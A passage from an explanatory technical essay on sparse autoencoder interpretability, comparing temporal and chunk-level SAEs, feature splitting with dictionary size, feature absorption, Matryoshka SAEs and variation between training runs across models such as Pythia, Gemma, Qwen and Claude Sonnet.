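$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{\exp s\bigl(\mathbf{z}_t^{(i)}, \mathbf{z}_{t-1}^{(i)}\bigr)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp s\bigl(\mathbf{z}_t^{(i)}, \mathbf{z}_{t-1}^{(j)}\bigr)}$$

and a matching term with the two tokens' roles reversed. It is low when the high-level features at one token resemble those at the previous token more than those in other passages. With two passages, similarities of 0.9 within a passage and 0.1 between passages give a loss of 0.37. If the features never changed at all, both similarities would be 1 and the loss would rise to 0.69, so the SAE can't succeed by keeping the same features on everywhere.

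The researchers trained these SAEs on layer 8 of Pythia-160M and layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with about 16,000 features and an average of 20 active per token. They then trained simple classifiers on the features' activations for a set of exam questions to identify the question's subject, the particular question, or the token's part of speech. Temporal SAEs did clearly better than ordinary BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs on subject and question, and about as well on part of speech. Temporal SAEs also explained almost as much of the variance in Gemma's activations, 75% compared with 75% and 76%.

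The contrastive loss seems to account for much of the improvement. When the researchers replaced it in Pythia with a simple penalty on changes between neighboring tokens, the score fell by 0.07 for subject and 0.10 for question. When they instead compared each token with a random earlier one, the score rose by 0.11 for question but fell by 0.10 for part of speech and 0.02 for subject. Rewarding longer persistence therefore made the features better at identifying the passage but not its subject.

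It is less clear that the dictionary as a whole became more semantic. Bhalla and colleagues measured how abruptly features change from one token to the next, where lower values mean smoother changes. In Gemma, the high-level features scored 0.10 and the rest 0.15, for 0.13 overall, the same as the ordinary BatchTopK dictionary. The new loss may mostly have sorted the features into slow and fast groups, which is useful but doesn't mean there are more abstract features.

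A context feature could be enough to identify an exam subject. When the researchers joined unrelated texts, some high-level features kept firing after the subject changed, which they interpret as the model retaining earlier context. Abstract features can also fire only briefly. Sonnet's code-error feature fires on a mistake and its addition feature on a function's name, so an objective that rewards persistence would tend to exclude both from the high-level group.

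### Encoding whole passages

The September 2026 paper *Beyond Token Scale* makes a bigger change. Its SAEs don't encode tokens at all. They encode the average activation over a "chunk" of 32 to 512 consecutive tokens. If the activation at token $t$ is a shared part $\mathbf{c}$ plus a part $\mathbf{u}_t$ specific to the token, the average over $L$ tokens is

$$\boldsymbol{\mu} = \mathbf{c} + \frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L} \mathbf{u}_t$$

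If the token-specific parts are independent and have mean zero, averaging over $L$ tokens reduces the expected squared length of the last term to $1/L$ of its single-token value, which is less than 1% for a chunk of 128 tokens. Averaging therefore removes most of the reward for learning token features before training begins.

A "Mean-Chunk" SAE reconstructs this average. A "Cross-Chunk" SAE predicts the average of the neighboring chunk in the same document. The model has processed that chunk separately, so details of wording that don't carry over are of little use. A "Joint-Chunk" SAE does both. The researchers compared these designs with BatchTopK and Temporal SAEs on layer 21 of the open model Qwen3.5-9B. Each dictionary had 65,536 features and was trained on the same billion tokens of The Pile.

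They also counted high-level features, which the Anthropic and OpenAI studies had not done. They drew 1,000 random features from each dictionary and gave a language model ten passages that strongly activated each one, all from different documents. A feature counted as high-level if at least six passages shared a meaning or function and no surface rule, such as a fixed phrase, a name or a punctuation pattern, could explain them. The share of high-level features was 17.2% for BatchTopK (95% interval about 15% to 20%) and 34.8% for Mean-Chunk (about 32% to 38%). For Joint-Chunk SAEs, it was between 29.5% and 34.4% at three of the four settings tested.

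The model, layer, text and dictionary size were the same, so the difference must come from the method, and a dictionary's share of abstract features doesn't depend on the model alone. Both of Anthropic's studies used token-level SAEs, so the method can't explain why Sonnet's features looked more abstract than the one-layer model's. But the difference between methods suggests that both sets of dictionaries may understate how much the models represent beyond individual tokens. The Temporal SAE scored 16.8%, no better than BatchTopK, which supports the suspicion that its loss mostly sorts features.

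The chunk-level SAEs also did better on tasks where shared wording was little help. In one test, the researchers took pairs of chunks that came from the same document but had few words in common, and used the features of one chunk to find the other among 749 candidates. The right chunk was in the top five 77.0% of the time with Cross-Chunk features and 64.1% with Temporal features.

The gap was larger in a test of "backtracking", where a text describes someone revising a plan. After the researchers rewrote the passages without cue words such as "wait", a Mean-Chunk feature still detected 66% of them, while the token-level features detected less than 5%. But the rewriting specifically avoided words that had activated the token-level features, and the researchers did not do the same for the chunk-level features. On the original passages, the Temporal SAE had the highest recall, averaged over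 five kinds of reasoning.

Chunk-level features can't replace token-level ones for every purpose. An average over 128 tokens shows that a passage contains something but not where it occurs. A single misspelled variable in a long program would also contribute very little to the average.

Some of the high-level features might also come from the text rather than from what the model has learned. Even in a network with random weights, the average activation over a passage about volcanoes would contain consistent traces of "lava", "ash" and "eruption". Those words tend to occur in the same documents, so an SAE could learn their sum as one feature, which the judge would probably describe as volcanic activity. Topic models find themes in this way from word counts alone. The retrieval test doesn't rule this out, because an SAE that has learned to link "lava" with "ash" can match a passage that contains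 only the first word to one that contains only the second. Repeating the count on a randomized copy of Qwen, as Heap and colleagues did for token-level SAEs in Pythia, would show how much of the 34.8% depends on what the model has learned.

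## The effect of dictionary size

A larger dictionary contains different features from a smaller one, even when both are trained on the same model with the same objective. Sonnet's dictionaries are far larger than the one-layer ones, so size alone could explain some of the contrast between the two studies. Extra entries can divide a broad feature into narrower ones, which is called feature splitting, or represent concepts that were too rare to have a feature in a smaller dictionary.

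### How features split in the one-layer model

In the 512-feature dictionary, Bricken and colleagues found one base64 feature, which seems to fire on every token of a base64 string. The 4,096-feature dictionary has three, which together cover about the same tokens. The 16,384-feature dictionary has many more.

Of the three features, one fires mainly on letters and one mainly on digits. These two also make slightly different predictions. The tokenizer normally merges two neighboring digits into one token, so a single-digit token is unlikely to be followed by another digit, and the digit feature raises the probability of a digit much less than the letter feature does. The third feature fires on base64 strings that encode ordinary text. The researchers' first clue was that it fires on "ICAgICAg", which decodes to six spaces.

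A rule about characters could find the same strings as this third feature, although the feature may sound abstract because it depends on what a string encodes. Base64 turns every three bytes into four characters, and each byte of plain ASCII text starts with a zero bit. The first character of each group of four must therefore be a capital letter or a letter from "a" to "f". In a random string, only about half of the groups would start this way. One context feature has split into three narrower ones, none of which depends on meaning.

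Token features split as well. The smallest dictionaries have features that seem to fire on every " P" at the start of a word, as when the tokenizer divides "Pattern" into " P" and "attern". In larger dictionaries, the researchers found by hand many " P" features that each fire in a different context and affect the prediction differently. They often saw pure token and context features split into token-in-context features.

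So enlarging the dictionary for the one-layer model added token-in-context features rather than abstract ones. Cho and colleagues' counts for GPT-2 Small are consistent with this, since single-token features made up a larger share of the wider dictionaries.

The 512-feature dictionary has three features for technical writing. Bricken and colleagues traced how these split in larger dictionaries by linking features with similar activations across dictionaries. The larger dictionaries separate "the" from "a" and one field from another, but some of the narrower features come from more than one broad feature, so the splits don't form a tree. One would expect this if a narrow feature combines a word with a context.

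### Why extra entries go to combinations

The L1 penalty favors such combinations because, in the earlier illustration, it is $\sqrt{2}\,\lambda$ for one joint feature and $2\lambda$ for two separate ones. With 100 words and 50 contexts, a dictionary with between 150 and 5,000 entries can hold all the separate features and add joint ones for the most common pairs.

Suppose that the frequencies of words and contexts are each inversely proportional to their rank, and that words and contexts are independent. The 338 most common word-context pairs would then be 7% of the possible pairs but 63% of all occurrences. A dictionary of 488 entries could hold features for those pairs as well as the 150 separate features. The most common word would have a joint feature for every context, the tenth most common for eight contexts, and the fiftieth for one. Similarly, one of the larger one-layer dictionaries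 has a hundred-odd features for "the".

Joint features compete for room with features for new concepts. A feature for something of strength $a$ leaves a loss of $a\lambda - \lambda^2/4$ each time it fires, by the same reasoning as in the previous section. If a pair occurs on a fraction $p$ of tokens, and a concept of strength 1 that has no feature yet occurs on a fraction $q$, the average savings from adding a feature for each are

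$$\text{joint feature: } p\left[(2-\sqrt{2})\lambda - \frac{\lambda^2}{4}\right] \qquad \text{new concept: } q\left(1-\frac{\lambda}{2}\right)^2$$

With the invented value $\lambda = 0.4$, these are about $0.19p$ and $0.64q$. The new concept is worth more unless the pair is at least 3.3 times as common. For example, a joint feature for a pair found on one token in 10,000 would be added before a feature for a concept found on one in 40,000. Once the common concepts have features, a growing dictionary should therefore add both joint features and features for new concepts.

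Training a TopK SAE similarly favors joining two features, because this frees one of the k active slots for another feature. If the language model has a direction for each pair, as Bricken and colleagues suspect, splitting recovers structure that exists in the model.

### Splitting and rare concepts in Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues found both effects in Sonnet. The 1-million-feature dictionary has one "San Francisco" feature, which splits into two in the 4-million dictionary and eleven in the 34-million one. The two larger dictionaries also have a group of earthquake features with no apparent counterpart among the nearby features in the smallest one.

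A narrower feature isn't necessarily less abstract. The smallest dictionary has a feature for popular tourist attractions, such as the Eiffel Tower, the Sistine Chapel and the Golden Gate Bridge. The largest dictionary has a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge alone, which still fires on mentions of the bridge in six languages and on a photograph of it. Splitting in the one-layer model tied features more closely to particular tokens, whereas in Sonnet it can also divide one concept into smaller concepts. Templeton and colleagues don't classify split features this way, so it is unclear which kind of splitting is more common in Sonnet.

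Scaling Monosemanticity tested how well its dictionaries cover rare concepts by giving Sonnet short prompts, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and taking the five features most active on the last token. Sonnet wrote an explanation of each feature, and a person judged whether any explanation singled out the concept. A feature explained as "mid-20th century physicists such as Richard Feynman" would fail, but one explained as such physicists, "especially Richard Feynman", would just pass.

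They then compared coverage with frequency, using 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. Common concepts usually had their own feature and rare ones usually didn't. The frequency at which a concept had a 50% chance of having one was slightly below one divided by the number of live features, in all three dictionaries:

| Sonnet dictionary | Live features | One divided by live features | "San Francisco" features |
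|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | About 1.0 million | 1 in 1.0 million tokens | 1 |
| 4 million | About 2.7 million | 1 in 2.7 million tokens | 2 |
| 34 million | About 11.7 million | 1 in 11.7 million tokens | 11 |

By this rule, a dictionary needs about a billion live features to include a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens. The largest dictionary evidently lacks features for much of what Sonnet has learned. Sonnet can list every London borough and name dozens of streets in many of them, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of the boroughs.

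A dictionary that lacks a feature for a specific concept may still represent that concept in its reconstruction through several broader features. Templeton and colleagues point out that a feature for large non-capital cities and one for places in New York State would together identify New York City.

The test gives little evidence of how abstract the new features are. The researchers chose concepts that a single word expresses with little ambiguity, and they looked for features on that word. A token feature for "beryllium" would count as covering the element just as much as a feature that also fires on descriptions of it. They also estimated frequency by searching for each concept's name between two spaces, so "lead" the verb counted as lead the metal.

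If frequency determines how large a dictionary must be to include a feature, an abstract concept should need a smaller dictionary than a single word for it, provided the model represents both equally strongly. Betrayal in any wording, for example, is at least as common as the word "betrayal", because it includes uses of that word. This extrapolates from named things to ideas, but it is consistent with the code-error and addition features both coming from Sonnet's smallest dictionary.

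Extending the rule to the one-layer model is more speculative. If it holds there, a concept would need to occur about once in 4,096 tokens to have an even chance of getting a feature in the main dictionary, and about once in 131,072 tokens in the largest, or somewhat more often if many features were dead. The main dictionary's feature for "pone" in journal citations fires on one token in 5,000, close to that dictionary's threshold. Sad or angry text must be far more common than one token in 131,072, even in a collection that leans towards science. So if the one-layer model really lacks emotion features, dictionary size is probably not the reason.

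### What is new in a larger dictionary

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, measured how much of a larger dictionary is new. They used eight dictionaries for layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 features, and compared each feature's direction with its closest match in a smaller dictionary. They called a feature "novel" if its cosine similarity to that match was below 0.7.

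Adding novel features from the larger dictionary to the smaller one generally improved the smaller dictionary's reconstructions. Adding the larger dictionary's other features tended to make them worse, because the smaller dictionary then represented the same information twice. When these features instead replaced their counterparts in the smaller dictionary, reconstruction improved on average and fewer features were active, as one would expect if the larger dictionary had split or combined the smaller one's features.

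In the 1,536-feature dictionary, 657 features (43%) had no close match in the 768-feature one, so most of the 768 extra entries captured information that the smaller dictionary had missed. Both dictionaries are tiny, though, with expansion factors of 1 and 2. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) puts the share of new features at about a third when a dictionary doubles in size.

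A novel feature is not necessarily abstract. Leask and colleagues show one that represents the common phrase "make sure", and the most similar features in the smaller dictionary have a cosine similarity to it of only about 0.3. The smaller dictionary's reconstruction error was 0.59 higher on text that activated this feature than on other text, while the larger dictionary's was only 0.29 higher, so the smaller dictionary was missing something in the activations.

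The researchers also trained a second SAE, a "meta-SAE", on the feature directions of a 49,152-feature dictionary. It rebuilt each direction from a dictionary of 2,304 parts, using four parts per feature on average. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for science, famous people, astronomy, German things, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. A feature for rugby included parts for sports, Ireland, and words starting with R.

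These parts closely resemble the features of smaller dictionaries trained directly on GPT-2's activations. A large dictionary may therefore still contain the broad ideas, spread over the directions of many narrow features, even if it has no separate entries for them. If so, counting entries by kind would understate how much general information the dictionary contains. However, the meta-SAE explains only 55% of the variance in the features' directions.

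Bricken and colleagues conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would find an ideal set of features, which smaller dictionaries summarize. Leask and colleagues conclude that no size gives a list that is both complete and made of indivisible units, because small dictionaries miss some features and large ones contain features that break down further. If they are right, the share of Sonnet's features that are abstract has no single value, because it could differ among the three dictionaries.

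### Broad features with holes

A broad feature can remain in a large dictionary but become unreliable. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) describes a Gemma Scope feature in layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B that fires on most tokens starting with "S" but not on "short". A separate feature for "short" fires instead. Its direction is about a fifth as well aligned with "starts with S" as the main feature's, but it activates about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of that information.

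The researchers checked that the model uses this information by having it name the first letter of "short". Deleting the "short" feature had a much larger effect on the answer than deleting any other feature. After they removed the "starts with S" component from the feature's direction, deleting the rest had no significant effect.

This is called feature absorption, and it lowers the sparsity penalty in the same way as combining a word and its context into one feature. "Short" always starts with S, so an SAE can represent it with two active features, one for "short" and one for "starts with S", or it can put both directions into the "short" feature and leave the general feature inactive. Unlike combining words with contexts, absorption needs no extra dictionary entries, because the dictionary has a feature for "short" either way.

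Chanin and colleagues isolated the cause in a small experiment with artificial data. They generated activations from four directions at right angles to each other and trained an SAE with four features on them. When the four directions occurred independently, the SAE recovered all of them perfectly. When the second direction occurred only if the first did, the SAE's first feature stopped firing whenever the second direction was present, and the direction of its second feature became a mixture of the first two directions.

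Absorption appeared in every language-model SAE tested, including L1 and TopK versions. In Gemma Scope, it was more common in dictionaries with 65,000 features than in those with 16,000, and more common when fewer features were active per token. The measure probably misses many cases because it counts only those where a single feature has taken over and the general feature is completely inactive.

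Abstract features can have the same problem as spelling features because they also cover many narrower cases. Suppose a small dictionary has a feature for betrayal, and a larger one adds a feature for Judas. In the larger dictionary, the betrayal feature might not fire on passages about Judas, even though the model still represents them as about betrayal. The feature would then fail a paraphrase test because of the dictionary. Checking which other features fire when an expected one doesn't would help identify such cases, especially in a dictionary as large as Sonnet's.

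Bussmann and colleagues found a more semantic example in a four-layer model trained on simple children's stories. One feature in a 300-feature dictionary fires on "she", "her", "girl" and names such as "Lily" and "Sue". In a 1,000-feature dictionary, the corresponding feature no longer fires on "Lily", which has its own feature. The general feature therefore appeared in a dictionary with fewer features than the 768 dimensions of the model's activations.

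### Keeping broad and narrow features together

The Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls, is an attempt to stop larger dictionaries from losing their broad features. Bussmann and colleagues choose a series of sizes, such as the first 100 features, the first 1,000 and the whole dictionary, and train each group to reconstruct the activation without the features that come after it. Apart from a small extra term, the loss is

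$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{k \in K} \lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}_{k} \rVert_2^2$$

where $K$ is the set of sizes and $\hat{\mathbf{x}}_k$ is the reconstruction from the first $k$ features. A separate mechanism keeps the activations sparse.

Because of the nesting, absorption increases the reconstruction error. Suppose the activation at "Lily" is the sum of a "female" direction and a "Lily" direction, again of length 1 and at right angles, and only the "female" feature belongs to the first group. The first group's squared error is 1 if that feature fires and 2 if it doesn't. In an ordinary L1 dictionary with $\lambda = 0.4$, keeping the feature silent would have reduced the penalty by about 0.23, much less than the extra error of 1.

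On artificial data arranged in a hierarchy, an ordinary SAE showed absorption, while the Matryoshka version recovered the original directions with little overlap. On Gemma-2-2B, with an average of 40 active features per token, Matryoshka SAEs had less absorption and were better at identifying and removing particular concepts, but their reconstructions were slightly worse. Their results on such tasks often held steady or improved as the dictionary grew, while other designs did worse.

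This suggests that large dictionaries lose broad features because of how researchers train them, not because the model lacks the broad concept. A Matryoshka SAE's broad features aren't necessarily abstract, though. "Punctuation mark" is broader than "comma" but still a feature for a small set of tokens. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that the nesting doesn't guarantee the same useful features across training runs or sparsity levels.

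### How much varies between training runs

Two dictionaries of the same size can also differ by chance. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs on identical data in the same order, changing only the random initialization. They then paired each feature in one dictionary with a feature in the other to maximize average similarity, once using encoder weights and once using decoder weights. They counted a feature as shared if both methods gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

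Two dictionaries of 32,768 features trained on an MLP in Pythia-160M shared 42% of their features. Two dictionaries of 131,072 features trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B shared only 30%. Within Pythia-160M, the overlap fell as the dictionaries grew. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine dictionaries for that model, about 35% of the features in a typical dictionary appeared in none of the other eight.

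Unshared features were harder to explain on average, but many had good explanations. One fires on "the" and other common words in formal and legal language, and another on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Both look like token-in-context features. The shared examples include a feature for percent signs and one for adverbs such as "often" and "sometimes". Paulo and Belrose chose these examples for their scores, so they aren't evidence that token-in-context features vary more than others. It would make sense if they did, because the uses of "the" can be divided into contexts in many ways.

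ReLU dictionaries with an L1 penalty, which both Anthropic studies used, were more consistent than TopK ones. Bricken and colleagues compared their main dictionary with one from a second one-layer model and found a median correlation of 0.72 between each feature's activations and those of its closest match. This suggests that the general character of the one-layer dictionaries wasn't specific to one run, though the figure isn't comparable with the percentages above, which depend on the features' weights.

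The results for individual features are less secure. Another 34-million-feature dictionary for Sonnet might lack some of the published features and have others that are just as striking. If a feature is missing from one dictionary, that is weak evidence that the model doesn't represent the concept. The share of abstract features could still be stable from run to run, just as two random samples of people can have the same average age. But Paulo and Belrose didn't sort the features by kind.

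### Size relative to the model

Even the smallest Sonnet dictionary has more features than the largest one-layer dictionary, but it is probably smaller relative to the model's width. Sonnet's width is unpublished, but one outside guess assumes it matches GPT-3's, at about 12,000. That would give the three Sonnet dictionaries expansion factors of about 83, 333 and 2,833, compared with 256 for the largest one-layer dictionary. If Sonnet's width were 30,000, the smallest dictionary's factor would be about 35.

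These are only guesses, but the smallest factor would exceed 256 only if Sonnet were less than 4,096 numbers wide. Some open models with about 8 billion parameters are that wide, and Sonnet is probably larger. The comparison also makes Sonnet's dictionary look relatively larger than it would if both factors were relative to the residual stream, because the factor of 256 is relative to the one-layer model's 512 neurons. The largest one-layer dictionary has a factor of 1,024 relative to that model's residual stream, which is 128 numbers wide.

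A larger expansion factor therefore can't easily explain why Sonnet's smallest dictionary has features for code errors and addition. The comparison isn't decisive, though, because most of the published analysis of one-layer models uses a dictionary with an expansion factor of only 8, and Sonnet may represent many more concepts per dimension.

Dictionaries for open models show that abstract features don't require a huge dictionary in absolute terms either. The Gemma 3 dictionaries with many features shared between English and Russian each have an eighth as many entries as the largest one-layer dictionary. The ordinary Qwen3.5-9B dictionary in *Beyond Token Scale* has half as many entries as that one-layer dictionary, and about a sixth of its features counted as high-level.

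Dictionary size probably affected which examples became famous. The Golden Gate Bridge has its own feature in Sonnet's largest dictionary, but a much smaller dictionary might have represented it only through features for tourist attractions, bridges and San Francisco. Those broader features could respond to the same photograph and foreign-language sentences, but would have made a less memorable demonstration.
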